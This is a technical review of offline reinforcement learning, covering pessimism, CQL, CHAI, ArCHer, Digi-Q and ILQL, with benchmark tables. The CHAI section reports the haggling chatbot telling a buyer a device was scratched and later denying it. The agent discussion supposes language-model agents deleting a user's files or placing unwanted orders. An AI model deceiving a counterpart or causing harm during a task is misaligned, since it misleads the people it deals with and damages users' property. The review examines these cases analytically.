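### Pessimism as a hidden constraint

Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, although nobody wrote the constraint into it:

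$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward recorded in the data, whether or not it is correct, and $V^\pi$ is the discounted total that policy π collects. The cost *c* is 1 for any combination of situation and action outside the data's support and 0 otherwise. Because costs are never negative, only a policy that stays within that support can meet the constraint.

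The data contain no rewards for steps outside them, so a pessimistic algorithm has to do well even if each such step is penalised by a large amount *R*. Suppose recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99. Discounted totals then lie between −100 and 100, so a policy can gain at most 200 by leaving the data. If the algorithm's policy does about as well as any policy that stays inside the data, even when *R* is 20,000, then its discounted number of outside steps can be at most roughly 200/20,000, or 0.01. This bound is the same for any recorded rewards in that range.

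The constraint applies to the whole run, so imitation doesn't achieve the same thing. An imitator takes recorded actions one at a time, and in the grid each of those actions was a step towards the lava.

Staying inside the data is useful only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call this property *positive data bias*. To measure it, they take every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for some wrong reward in a chosen set, and find how far the worst of them falls short of the best policy under the true reward. The smaller the shortfall, the stronger the bias. Data from an optimal policy have the strongest possible bias, because the only way to stay inside them is to act optimally. Data from a bad policy can also have positive data bias if bad runs end early, which they call *length bias*. An expert's data can lack positive data bias if the expert occasionally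 takes a terrible action, since that action is then inside the support.

When the bias is positive and the data include the best policy's actions, the theorem guarantees that training on any reward in the set produces a near-optimal policy that is unlikely ever to leave the data. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because either correct rewards or a positive bias is enough.

They also point out that if the data are biased against what the user wants, training on the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour, and relabelling the data cannot easily remove that bias. The hospital whose doctors all prescribe the kidney-damaging drug would face this problem even with the correct reward if its records contained no alternative.

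### Sixteen thousand agents

Li and colleagues compared five algorithms by training about 16,000 agents, including the runs they used to choose settings. The theorem covers two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, which train the policy against a value network trained to give low estimates consistent with the data. The other three, CQL, implicit Q-learning and the decision transformer, are not on the theorem's list of covered algorithms. The decision transformer learns to predict the next action from the history and a target total reward.

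The tasks included the three walking and running robots from D4RL, with five datasets each. The table gives ATAC's scores on seven of the fifteen datasets, on the usual scale. Each score is the average of ten training runs.

| Data | Imitation | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, log of an agent's training | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
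| Walker2d, mediocre policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert mixed | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Training on wrong rewards worked best on Hopper data from a mediocre policy. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, and in this dataset a run's score is almost proportional to its length. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average. Policies that ATAC trained on the true rewards lasted 808 steps, and those it trained on the negated rewards lasted 998, out of a possible 1,000. Hopper's true reward includes 1 for each step the robot stays upright, so a policy that only avoids falling already earns a good part of the score.

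Agents trained on wrong rewards did worse when the data came from many different policies, as in the log of an agent's training. Such data contain many ways to stay upright, some of them poor, and the constraint does not distinguish between them. With the true rewards, ATAC scored 101.5 when trained on Hopper's varied log and 84.8 when trained on the mediocre policy's data. With negated rewards, it scored 48.1 and 91.5 respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that a more diverse dataset can be a disadvantage when the reward is unreliable, which contradicts the usual advice to collect data as widely as possible.

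Falling does not end an episode in HalfCheetah, so every run lasts 1,000 steps and a run's length does not indicate how good it was. On the mediocre data, training with wrong rewards scored about the same as imitation. On the mixture of mediocre and expert data, ATAC did much worse than imitation, because the dataset contains full-length runs with scores from 0 to nearly 100.

Li and colleagues tested a different kind of bias on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. For each of 15 tasks, they used data from 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs of the same controller with added noise, and they tested the policies on goals absent from the data. At inserting a peg, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with negated ones. At picking an object from a bin, imitation succeeded 72% of the time and ATAC only 41%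 with true rewards. Li and colleagues had changed the environment so that a run ended, with a flag, when the arm reached its goal. They note that the original version, in which all runs last 500 steps, generally has no positive bias.

### Conservative Q-learning on Walker2d

CQL did much worse than ATAC with wrong rewards, and on Walker2d it failed almost completely unless the data came from an expert.

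| Walker2d data | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated | True rewards, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Log of an agent's training | 74.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mediocre and expert mixed | 109.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 | −0.2 |
| Expert | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 | 108.3 |

The recorded runs of the mediocre policy lasted 840 steps on average, but the policy CQL learned from the same runs with rewards set to zero fell after about 105 steps. A penalty on unseen actions therefore does not reliably keep a policy inside the data.

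However, the last column suggests that the wrong rewards were not the main cause of CQL's collapse. Before training with wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the robot fell, because a policy could otherwise have satisfied the constraint by falling as the robot did in the data. CQL collapsed just as badly when they deleted the falls and kept the true rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable when no episode in the data has a proper end. Giving CQL the same network design as ATAC did not help, but ATAC and PSPI scored about the same on Walker2d's mediocre data with or without the falls.

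### What pessimism did not supply

Factors other than pessimism also contributed to the successes. The environment's designers made a fall end the episode, which marks falls as bad whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues then deleted the falls. On Hopper's random data, this alone raised ATAC's score with true rewards from 5.6 to 18.8, most of the way to the 22.6 it got with zero rewards.

They also chose each algorithm's settings separately for every dataset and type of reward, testing up to four combinations in the simulator and keeping the one with the best true score. This treats all the rewards equally, so the comparisons between them are fair. But someone without a correct reward could not have chosen settings this way, and so might well get lower scores.

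For benchmarks, Li and colleagues sensibly suggest training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true ones, to see how much of its score comes from the data alone.

### Deleting the unsafe steps

Their theorem implies that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays inside the data, then a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a policy that visits only safe states, with high probability. The people or programs that produced the data need not have behaved safely, since someone can delete the unsafe parts afterwards.

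Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated point or car moves around, presses buttons or pushes objects while avoiding hazards. The simulator assigns a cost to each unsafe step. They deleted these steps and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with the true rewards. They compared the results with those of the best specialised safe-learning algorithm on each task, which used all the data, including the costs.

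ATAC kept its total cost within the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, and PSPI did so on 6. The specialised algorithms did so on 7, even with the best one picked for each task, so simple deletion did about as well as methods designed for the purpose. Deletion did badly on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, where ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit. The specialised algorithms also exceeded the limit on three of those four tasks, but by less. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

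Deleting a harmful action from the data does not add a safe one. If every recorded continuation from some position was unsafe, no safe policy stays within the remaining data, and the corollary no longer applies. This may be part of what went wrong on the circle tasks, although Li and colleagues suggest only that those datasets are hard to learn from.

### Related tests before and since

An independent group had already seen part of the effect in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), which set all the rewards in D4RL datasets to zero or to the dataset's average. Offline algorithms did not need the true rewards when the data came only from experts, but the uninformative rewards clearly lowered performance in a maze with randomly placed goals. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) used the same test to find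 tasks where such rewards lowered performance by more than 25%. They included two mazes, a traffic simulation, a kitchen task and HalfCheetah's random data, none of which depends mainly on staying upright.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found the same link between diverse data and reliable rewards in scheduling jobs on machines. Random schedules were good training data for conservative offline learning when the reward tracked the real objective at every step and all runs had equal length. Using a cruder reward hurt training on random data more than training on data with more expert structure, as did ending runs at random with a 10% chance at each step. Unlike the falls in Hopper, these random endings had nothing to do with failure, so they removed data without marking anything as bad.

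In *DiWA* (2025), every CQL run diverged. The training data were unstructured recordings of a robot being moved around, with rewards from an image classifier that detected 98% of successes, but only 41% of the successes it reported were real. *DiWA* attributes the failure to false rewards spreading through the value estimates, the scarcity of successful examples, and errors about unseen actions. It presents a rival method, but also describes the comparison as unfair to CQL.

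Language models have shown a similar-sounding effect. In training where a program checks the model's answers, models from the Qwen2.5-Math family improved on standard tests even when the rewards were random or incorrect. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes this to recall of memorised answers, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of one model learned different things from the same answers and the same random rewards, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data. These explanations do not involve a penalty on unseen actions, so the results neither support nor contradict Li and colleagues.

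### The safety conditions and language-model agents

Li and colleagues hoped that one-sided data could teach a model not to produce hateful speech without anyone having to collect examples of it. They tested only simulated agents, so the discussion of language-model agents below is an argument, not a finding. It considers the corollary's conditions one by one.

**The data cover only safe states.** This condition fails if the language model itself counts as the behaviour policy. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so every command is inside its support and the constraint forbids nothing. A designer would have to set a probability threshold and treat any command below it as unseen.

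A threshold would still permit many dangerous commands. Pretraining text includes manuals, forum answers and scripts with commands for wiping disks and deleting databases, and a warning against such a command usually quotes it. Removing these passages would be much harder than removing steps in Safety Gymnasium, where the simulator had already labelled each one. Whether a command does harm often depends on the machine. Deleting a folder is routine if it contains temporary files, but a disaster if it contains the only copy of someone's thesis.

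A log of agent sessions would be easier to clean. If the agent works in an isolated copy of a computer, a program can check after each command whether files have disappeared, and the designer can drop the sessions where they have. This removes only the harmful sessions that the check detects. The value network could also learn to treat all deletions as nearly alike and give a dangerous one a high value with little uncertainty. Steier observes that pessimism cannot correct such systematic errors, because they do not show up as uncertainty.

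Session length is also a poor guide to how well an agent behaved. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, but an agent that deletes the wrong files often carries on, and its attempts at repair make the transcript longer. An agent that succeeds may finish quickly. Unless the designer ends the recording at the first harm and marks success explicitly, as Li and colleagues did in Meta-World, long sessions could easily be the worse ones.

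The guarantee assumes that some safe policy stays inside the data. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program that nobody else has seen. Once the agent has read the first file, its history matches nothing in any log. If being inside the data requires an exact match, no policy can stay inside, and the guarantee does not apply. The agent must still choose a command, and it will use whatever estimates remain after the penalty.

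A designer could satisfy the condition by adding many sessions in which the agent stops and asks the user what to do. Stopping to ask every time would then be a safe policy, but it would never fix the bug. The theorem guarantees good performance only if the data also contain the best policy's actions, and for a new task they may not. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced before training. A strict constraint to stay inside the data would prevent the model from learning such behaviour.

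Comparing commands by type instead of exact text makes it easier for a safe policy to stay inside the data, since almost any session consists of familiar types such as reading a file or running a test. But it also makes behaviour inside the data much less likely to be safe. Suppose an agent deletes a temporary folder in thousands of logged sessions. Comparing exact text would penalise both deleting a temporary folder with a new name and deleting the user's home directory, since neither command is in the log. Comparing types would penalise neither, since both are deletions. Grouping commands by whether the files can be recovered as well as by type would separate the two, but to choose that grouping the designer must already know what makes a deletion harmful.

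## Scoring whole messages and screen actions with CHAI and Digi-Q

Almost every message in a log of conversations is unique, which is a problem for an offline algorithm that treats a whole message as one action. To get round this, CHAI, a chatbot that haggles over second-hand goods, and Digi-Q, an agent that operates an Android phone, both use a language model to propose a handful of actions and a second network, trained on the log by Q-learning, to score them. This design restricts unseen actions even without a penalty, because the system can only choose an action that the language model has proposed. One version of CHAI also adds CQL's penalty, which makes it an early test of that penalty on language.

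### A chatbot that haggles

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a chatbot to play the seller in CraigslistBargain, a dataset in which pairs of online workers played buyer and seller and negotiated by text over 6,682 advertisements from the classifieds site Craigslist. At each turn, a player can send a message, offer a price, accept an offer or reject it. The chatbot's reward is ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection. For example, selling a bicycle listed at $100 for $80 gives a reward of 8.

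The language model is GPT-2 medium, which Verma and colleagues fine-tuned on the dialogues with each price replaced by a placeholder. The Q-function is a small two-layer network that takes as input GPT-2's numerical summaries of the conversation and a candidate message, along with a price and the type of response.

After each buyer message, the language model generates five candidate replies and the program samples five prices. The Q-function scores all 25 combinations. CHAI then picks one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, because always taking the highest score made the replies too uniform. One point of score corresponds to 10% of the list price, so a reply expected to earn that much more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be sent.

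### Three versions of the training target

The simplest version, *proposal sampling*, changes only the Bellman update. The usual maximum covers every possible reply, including strings of words that no seller would write and whose values the network can only guess. Proposal sampling takes the maximum over the language model's proposals instead:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{i} Q(s', a_i), \qquad a_i \sim \text{language model}$$

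Verma and colleagues saved computing time by generating five messages in advance for every recorded turn and pairing them with prices between 70% and 100% of the last offer. BCQ, the policy-constraint method described earlier, works in much the same way. Taking the maximum can still select a proposal that the network overrates, but all the proposals resemble the training dialogues, so the errors should be smaller.

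The *conservative* version keeps all of this and adds CQL's penalty.

The *behaviour-regularised* version constrains only the price. A network learns to propose prices, and its training objective subtracts the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between its prices and a simple model of the recorded offers. The language model still writes the messages. The target uses the average value of the proposals rather than the highest.

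### Results against simulated buyers

Verma and colleagues tested each seller in 200 conversations with each of five simulated buyers. One buyer followed fixed rules, and a "stingy" variant of it conceded less at each step. The other three were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for utility, fairness or long conversations. The main baselines were *retrieval agents* from 2018, which choose a type of move, such as a counter-offer, then look up a sentence that expresses it. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a sale, then average revenue as a fraction of the list price, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

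| Seller | Rule-based buyer | Stingy buyer | All five buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, proposal sampling | 61.5%, 0.48 | 57.5%, 0.39 | 81.9%, 0.65 |
| CHAI, conservative | 74.0%, 0.51 | 77.5%, 0.49 | 88.7%, 0.67 |
| CHAI, behaviour-regularised | 62.0%, 0.52 | 47.0%, 0.38 | 79.8%, 0.65 |
| Language model alone | 48.5%, 0.29 | 51.5%, 0.27 | 32.9%, 0.21 |
| Retrieval agent, rewarded for length | 53.0%, 0.46 | 49.0%, 0.37 | 80.4%, 0.66 |
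| Retrieval agent, rewarded for fairness | 84.0%, 0.70 | 80.0%, 0.59 | 72.8%, 0.54 |
| Retrieval agent, rewarded for utility | 1.0%, 0.01 | 0.0%, 0.00 | 42.4%, 0.42 |

The conservative penalty helped a little. With it, CHAI closed 6.8 percentage points more sales than with proposal sampling, a gap of about four standard errors, but its revenue was only 0.02 higher, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the gain came from the two rule-based buyers. Against the other three, the versions of CHAI were within 3.5 points of one another. Verma and colleagues concluded that the choice of offline method mattered far less than combining a language model with a Q-function. The table supports this, since the language model alone earned 0.21 and every version of CHAI earned about three times as much.

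The conservative version of CHAI closed significantly more sales than the best retrieval agent, but its revenue was statistically indistinguishable from that agent's. The comparison with earlier systems therefore favours CHAI less clearly than the paper's claim that it "consistently bargains for better prices" suggests. CHAI's clearer advantages are that it was steadier across buyers and didn't need a hand-designed list of bargaining moves.

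The reward made a much bigger difference than the penalty. In a separate test of 50 conversations per setting against one simulated buyer, a version of CHAI rewarded only for the sale price held out for 96% of the list price on average, sold 34% of the time and earned 0.29. When the reward also included a penalty for rejection, larger than the one in the final system, CHAI sold 90% of the time and earned 0.68.

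Sixteen people also haggled with the chatbots and rated the conversations from 1 to 5. CHAI scored 3.9 for coherence, compared with 2.7 for the language model alone and 2.5 for the retrieval agent rewarded for utility. Verma and colleagues tested only the proposal-sampling version of CHAI with people, so the study gives no evidence of how people react to the conservative version. The retrieval agent they chose was also the weakest of the three retrieval agents in the simulated tests.

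### What the penalty can reach

No program can compute CQL's sum over all possible actions when the actions are messages, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 messages of twenty tokens. *CHAI* gives the formula with the full sum and doesn't explain how it was approximated. Any workable approximation has to sample messages, and the only source of messages in the system is the language model.

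If so, the penalty acts directly only on messages that the language model proposes. The value of a message that the model never writes may still be far too high, but this does no harm because the message is never a candidate. The limit on new behaviour therefore comes mostly from the language model. If it would write a certain clever reply once in a thousand attempts, the chance that this reply is among five candidates is 0.5%. The rest of the time, the reply can't be chosen, however high its Q-value.

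The same filter removes nonsense but lets through anything harmful that sellers commonly write. In one conversation, a buyer asked the proposal-sampling version whether a wireless device was damaged. It replied that there was a small scratch on the front. When the buyer mentioned the scratch a few messages later, it said the device was not scratched. One of these statements must be false, but both are ordinary things for a seller to write. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward encourages CHAI to be truthful. A penalty on unfamiliar messages wouldn't do so either.

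### Training the proposer as well

CHAI trains a Q-function but keeps its language model fixed. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains both. Its critic, or value network, scores whole messages, and the language model learns token by token, with the critic's score as its reward at the end of each message. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls ArCHer the pioneering work on assigning credit at two levels in language-model agents.

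Scoring whole messages instead of single tokens shortens the chain of estimates along which errors can spread. Zhou and colleagues showed that their worst-case bound on the critic's error is γ√L times as large if the critic scores single tokens, where L is the maximum length of a message in tokens. That is about 7.6 times for γ = 0.95 and L = 64, though the actual errors may differ by less because these are upper bounds. Token-level training is also slow. On one of their tasks, the token-level method implicit language Q-learning took more than ten days to converge, while imitating the best recorded runs took less than a day.

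Zhou and colleagues compared ArCHer with CHAI on text games and a simulated web shop, where both could keep training on new attempts. CHAI improved faster at first but often ended up performing worse. They suspect that choosing among a fixed model's proposals leaves little room for improvement. They had removed CHAI's conservative penalty, which is meant for offline learning, so the result is evidence about the fixed proposer, not about pessimism.

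A smaller offline experiment shows why a designer might still want to keep the proposer fixed. In Twenty Questions, the agent loses a point for each question until it guesses a hidden word, so −20 means it never succeeds. Plain imitation of the recorded games scored −16.8. Training the language model directly on the critic's scores lowered the result to −20, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the fact that nothing discouraged unseen actions. Adding an imitation term raised it to −15.3. The best result, −14.1, came from training the critic with implicit Q-learning and the language model with *advantage-weighted regression*, which imitates the recorded messages but gives more weight to those with better estimated values. Zhou and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and they did not test CQL's penalty in it.

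### Scoring actions on a phone screen

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, gives two reasons for training such agents offline: each step on a real device takes half a second to two seconds, and some mistakes, such as unintended purchases, are irreversible. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on an earlier model's recorded attempts at tasks on simulated Android phones. They had 1,000 to 1,300 attempts for each of two sets of tasks, one general and one about web shopping. Each action is a short text command, such as a click at given screen coordinates. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, judged at each step whether the task was complete, and this judgement was the reward.

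Digi-Q has no conservative penalty. The survey describes it as using variants of implicit or conservative Q-learning, but the equations in *Digi-Q* are a plain Bellman update with a second network for the value of a situation:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \text{average of } Q(s,a') \text{ over actions } a' \text{ drawn from the policy}$$

Averaging matters because random errors can cancel out. In the six-action example at the start, the highest estimate was 2.4, for an action worth nothing, but the average of the six estimates is 0.17, the same as the average of the true values. If a policy chose equally among the six, its estimate for the situation would be correct, and no error would travel back to earlier situations. Averaging doesn't help with an error that affects most of the sampled actions in the same direction.

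Digi-Q takes a maximum over actions only once, after the Q-function has finished learning. For each recorded situation, an imitating model samples 16 actions. The algorithm picks the one with the highest Q-value and trains the policy to imitate it if it is better than the average for that situation. An overrated action can therefore mislead the policy in one situation but can't distort the values of others. The drawback is that V measures how well the agent would do if it kept acting roughly as before, so an action's score leaves out opportunities that only a better policy could exploit.

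Bai and colleagues also had to improve the network's inputs, which were the internal features of a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text). An off-the-shelf model often couldn't predict whether a given click would open a new page. A Q-function built on such features may ignore the action, or amplify noise in its estimates for unseen actions. The researchers therefore first trained the model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen, then froze it and trained a small network on top, amounting to about 1% of the parameters.

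### Digi-Q's results and ablations

The table gives success rates on test instructions, in percent. DigiRL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, estimates only the value of situations, so it can evaluate only the action that the agent took.

| Agent | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoUI, the model behind the recorded data | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| Imitation of successful records | 54.5 | 43.8 |
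| DigiRL, offline | 59.0 | 47.6 |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2 | 58.0 |
| DigiRL, with online practice | 74.5 | 57.3 |

Digi-Q's headline improvement of 21.2% over offline DigiRL is relative, and amounts to 10 to 12 percentage points. Digi-Q did almost as well as the version of DigiRL that could practise on the phones. Each test used 96 instructions, and each offline method was run three times. Some shopping sites had begun to block agents by the time of the tests, which probably lowered the shopping scores.

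Bai and colleagues then changed one component at a time and repeated the shopping test. The success rate fell from 58.0% to 31.9% when they used the vision-language model without the extra training, to 47.6% with features from older, smaller models, and to 37.5% when they replaced the Bellman update with the recorded outcome of each attempt. The Bellman update can spread errors through an offline Q-function, but here, with candidates from an imitating model and an average as the target, it added about 20 percentage points.

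They also kept the same Q-function and changed only how the policy learned from it. The last column is the KL divergence between the learned policy and the recorded data.

| How the policy learns | Success (%) | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the data collector | 25.0 | 0 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 19.4 | 2.84 |
| Imitating the best of 16 samples | 58.0 | 3.28 |
| Policy gradient, as in ArCHer | 37.5 | 7.15 |

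The policy that moved furthest from the data was not the best, and its results varied most between runs. Imitating the best of 16 actions moved the policy only slightly further than advantage-weighted regression did, but achieved three times the success rate. Whether a policy improves therefore depends more on which actions it moves towards than on how far it moves.

The 19.4% is suspicious, though, because DigiRL also uses advantage-weighted regression, with what should be a worse value estimate, and scored 47.6% on the same tasks. The method's caution therefore can't fully explain a score below the data collector's.

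Digi-Q's success rate rose as the number of sampled actions increased from 1 to 16. An action that the imitating model would produce once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples, compared with 0.5% among CHAI's five. More samples make both good and bad rare actions available, and the Q-function has to distinguish them. Digi-Q's reward depends only on whether the task was completed, so an action that finished the task and also placed an unwanted order could still score highest.

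### Better proposals or better scores

Few researchers have built on this approach. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods based on action values remain largely unexplored for language models. The closest successor to Digi-Q is the web-browsing agent in *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026). The vision-language model is left unchanged and proposes three actions at each step. A scorer that uses implicit Q-learning rates them, and the agent executes the one with the highest score. On 590 tasks on live websites, the success rates were as follows.

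| Model | One proposed action | Random choice of three | Highest-scored of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |

Asking for three actions and picking one at random made the two stronger models worse, so the gain must come from the scores rather than the additional options. Biré and colleagues trained a scorer, let the resulting agent browse, added its new attempts to the data and trained again. The agent thus tried out some of the actions that earlier scorers had overrated, a correction that strictly offline learning lacks.

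To see what still went wrong, they analysed a flight-booking task that the 7B model always failed and GPT-4.1 always completed. They concluded that the main bottleneck was the smaller model's proposals, since a scorer can only select from the actions proposed. Their test treated GPT-4.1's action at each step as the correct one. A different but equally good proposal would have counted as a failure, so they may have overstated the problem.

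*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) shows that a critic whose bias can be as large as B for each action can reverse the order of any two actions whose true scores differ by 2B or less, and that collecting more attempts does not help. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent proposed four actions at each step, ran each one in a copy of the environment, and continued with the one whose resulting situation the critic valued most. Its success rate was 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote. Yet when the critic gave two candidates different values, it ordered them correctly only 57% of the time. It ordered 11 of 12 pairs correctly when one action always led to success and the other never did, so it was reliable mainly when the choice strongly affected success. Running the candidates in a copy also lets the critic score an unseen action by its result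 instead of its wording, but the designer must be able to copy the environment, which rules out most live websites.

Other recent systems build on ArCHer's two-level design. *VETTA* (2026) uses one small shared network to estimate values for both whole turns and tokens, and reports higher overall success than competing methods on four benchmarks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) trains a message-level critic offline on single steps, also with implicit Q-learning. Neither critic relies on CQL's penalty.

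Some training methods penalise actions other than the recorded one more crudely than CQL does. *Cross-Environment Neural Reranking for Sample-Efficient Action Selection in Text-Based Agents* (2026) trains a scorer with a label of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every action in a set of negatives. If one of the negatives would have worked just as well, the scorer still learns to reject it. In CQL, a high recorded reward can counteract the penalty, whereas these labels contain no information about how good the alternatives are.

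*GUI-Libra* (2026) analyses the same mistake in agents that earn credit only for matching a demonstrated screen action. Suppose a menu button and a keyboard shortcut both open the right page, a third action breaks the task, and the record contains only the menu button. A policy that uses the button half the time and the shortcut half the time always succeeds, but matches the record only 50% of the time. A policy that uses the button 60% of the time and the harmful action 40% of the time matches the record more often, but succeeds only 60% of the time. Unseen actions earn no credit whether they help or harm, so training on this score can replace the shortcut with the action that breaks the task.

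## Penalising single tokens in implicit language Q-learning

CHAI and Digi-Q score whole messages, so they can choose only among the few that a language model proposes. Treating each token as an action removes this limit, because a network can output a value for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens at once.

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) built implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) on this idea in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. ILQL learns token values from a fixed log without using the values of tokens missing from it. It still includes CQL's conservative penalty, because the model can choose those missing tokens when it generates text.

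### Learning from recorded tokens only

ILQL fine-tunes GPT-2 small to output two quantities after each token of a conversation. Q(h, a) is the value of continuing the history *h* with token *a*, and V(h) is the value of the history itself. The update for Q uses V instead of a maximum over possible next tokens:

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(h')$$

V therefore has to estimate how good the best continuation is without looking at tokens that nobody recorded. ILQL does this with *expectile regression*, a form of least squares that weights errors differently depending on their direction. With *u* = Q(h, a) − V(h) for a recorded token, the loss is

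$$L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u^2 & \text{if } u > 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.5, V is the average of the recorded Q-values. A higher τ gives more weight to errors where V is too low, so V moves towards the highest recorded Q-value. Suppose a token with a Q-value of 1 makes up 10% of the record after some history, and the other recorded tokens have a Q-value of 0. V is then 0.1 at τ = 0.5, 0.5 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99. Snell and colleagues used τ between 0.6 and 0.9.

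Researchers call this *in-sample learning*, because every value in the update belongs to a recorded action. In the six-action example at the start, the record contains only action 1 in situation B, so V(B) is 1.0 whatever τ is, and the update never uses the mistaken value of 2.4 for action 4.

A high expectile also helps when good behaviour is rare in the log. To show this, Snell and colleagues generated games of Wordle, in which a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and loses a point for each wrong guess. Strong players produced 9% of the games and averaged −2.6. Another 45.5% came from players who opened with the same two good guesses, then repeated them until they lost, scoring −6. Mediocre players produced the rest and averaged −4.3. Across the first two groups, games with the good opening averaged −5.4, which is worse than mediocre play. A method that learns the average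 outcome therefore tends to avoid the good opening, while ILQL more often gave the higher value to the better action.

### Why the model still needs a penalty when it writes

ILQL does not train a new policy from these values. It trains a separate copy of GPT-2 to imitate the log and adjusts that model's probabilities while it writes:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \;\propto\; p(a \mid h)\; e^{\beta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

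Here *p* is the imitation model's probability, and the multiplier β sets how much the values count. This β is different from the one in the CQL formulas, which stood for the behaviour policy. When β is 0, the model only imitates, and when β is infinite, it always picks the token with the highest Q-value, regardless of *p*.

This rule applies to all 50,000 tokens, including those that never followed a similar history in the log. Training did not set the Q-values of those tokens, so the values are whatever the network happens to output. The imitation model gives such tokens a small but nonzero probability. If one of them has a probability of 0.01% and its Q-value is too high by 2, while every other token has Q equal to V, the rule raises that token's probability to 23% when β is 4 and to 99.9% when β is 8.

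Snell and colleagues considered two remedies. The first cuts off the imitation model's unlikely tokens, for example with top-p filtering, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. The second penalises unseen tokens by pushing down their values during training, as CQL does. They found that both often worked, and chose the penalty because it needed less tuning when generating text.

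### The penalty is the ordinary language-modelling loss

For one recorded token *a*, CQL's log-sum-exp penalty is the log-sum-exp of all the Q-values minus the Q-value of *a*. One step of algebra turns this into something familiar:

$$\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(h,a')} - Q(h,a) \;=\; -\log \frac{e^{Q(h,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(h,a')}}$$

The fraction on the right is the softmax, which language models use to turn their scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. Adding CQL's penalty is therefore the same as training the Q-values to predict the next token in the log, as if they were a language model's scores. The robot experiments had to estimate the sum from sampled actions, but with a finite vocabulary the network can compute it exactly, using no more computation than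 ordinary language-model training.

If this were the only term in the loss, the Q-values would end up as the logarithms of the token frequencies, plus a constant. The rewards pull them away from this. In a table with a separate entry for each history and token, the two forces balance at

$$Q = y - \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{s}{f} - 1\right)$$

where *y* is the Bellman target, *f* is the token's share of the record after that history, and *s* is its softmax probability under the Q-values. This is CQL's formula from earlier with *s* in the place of μ. The factor of one half appears because ILQL does not halve its squared error.

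Suppose two tokens lead to equally good results, but one appears 90% of the time in the training data and the other 10%. With α at 1, the setting Snell and colleagues used for dialogue, the rarer token's estimated value ends up 0.97 below the common one's. The rule for generating text then multiplies by the imitation model's probability, which penalises the token for its rarity a second time. With β at 4, its probability falls from 10% to 0.2%.

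### Wordle, dialogue and Reddit

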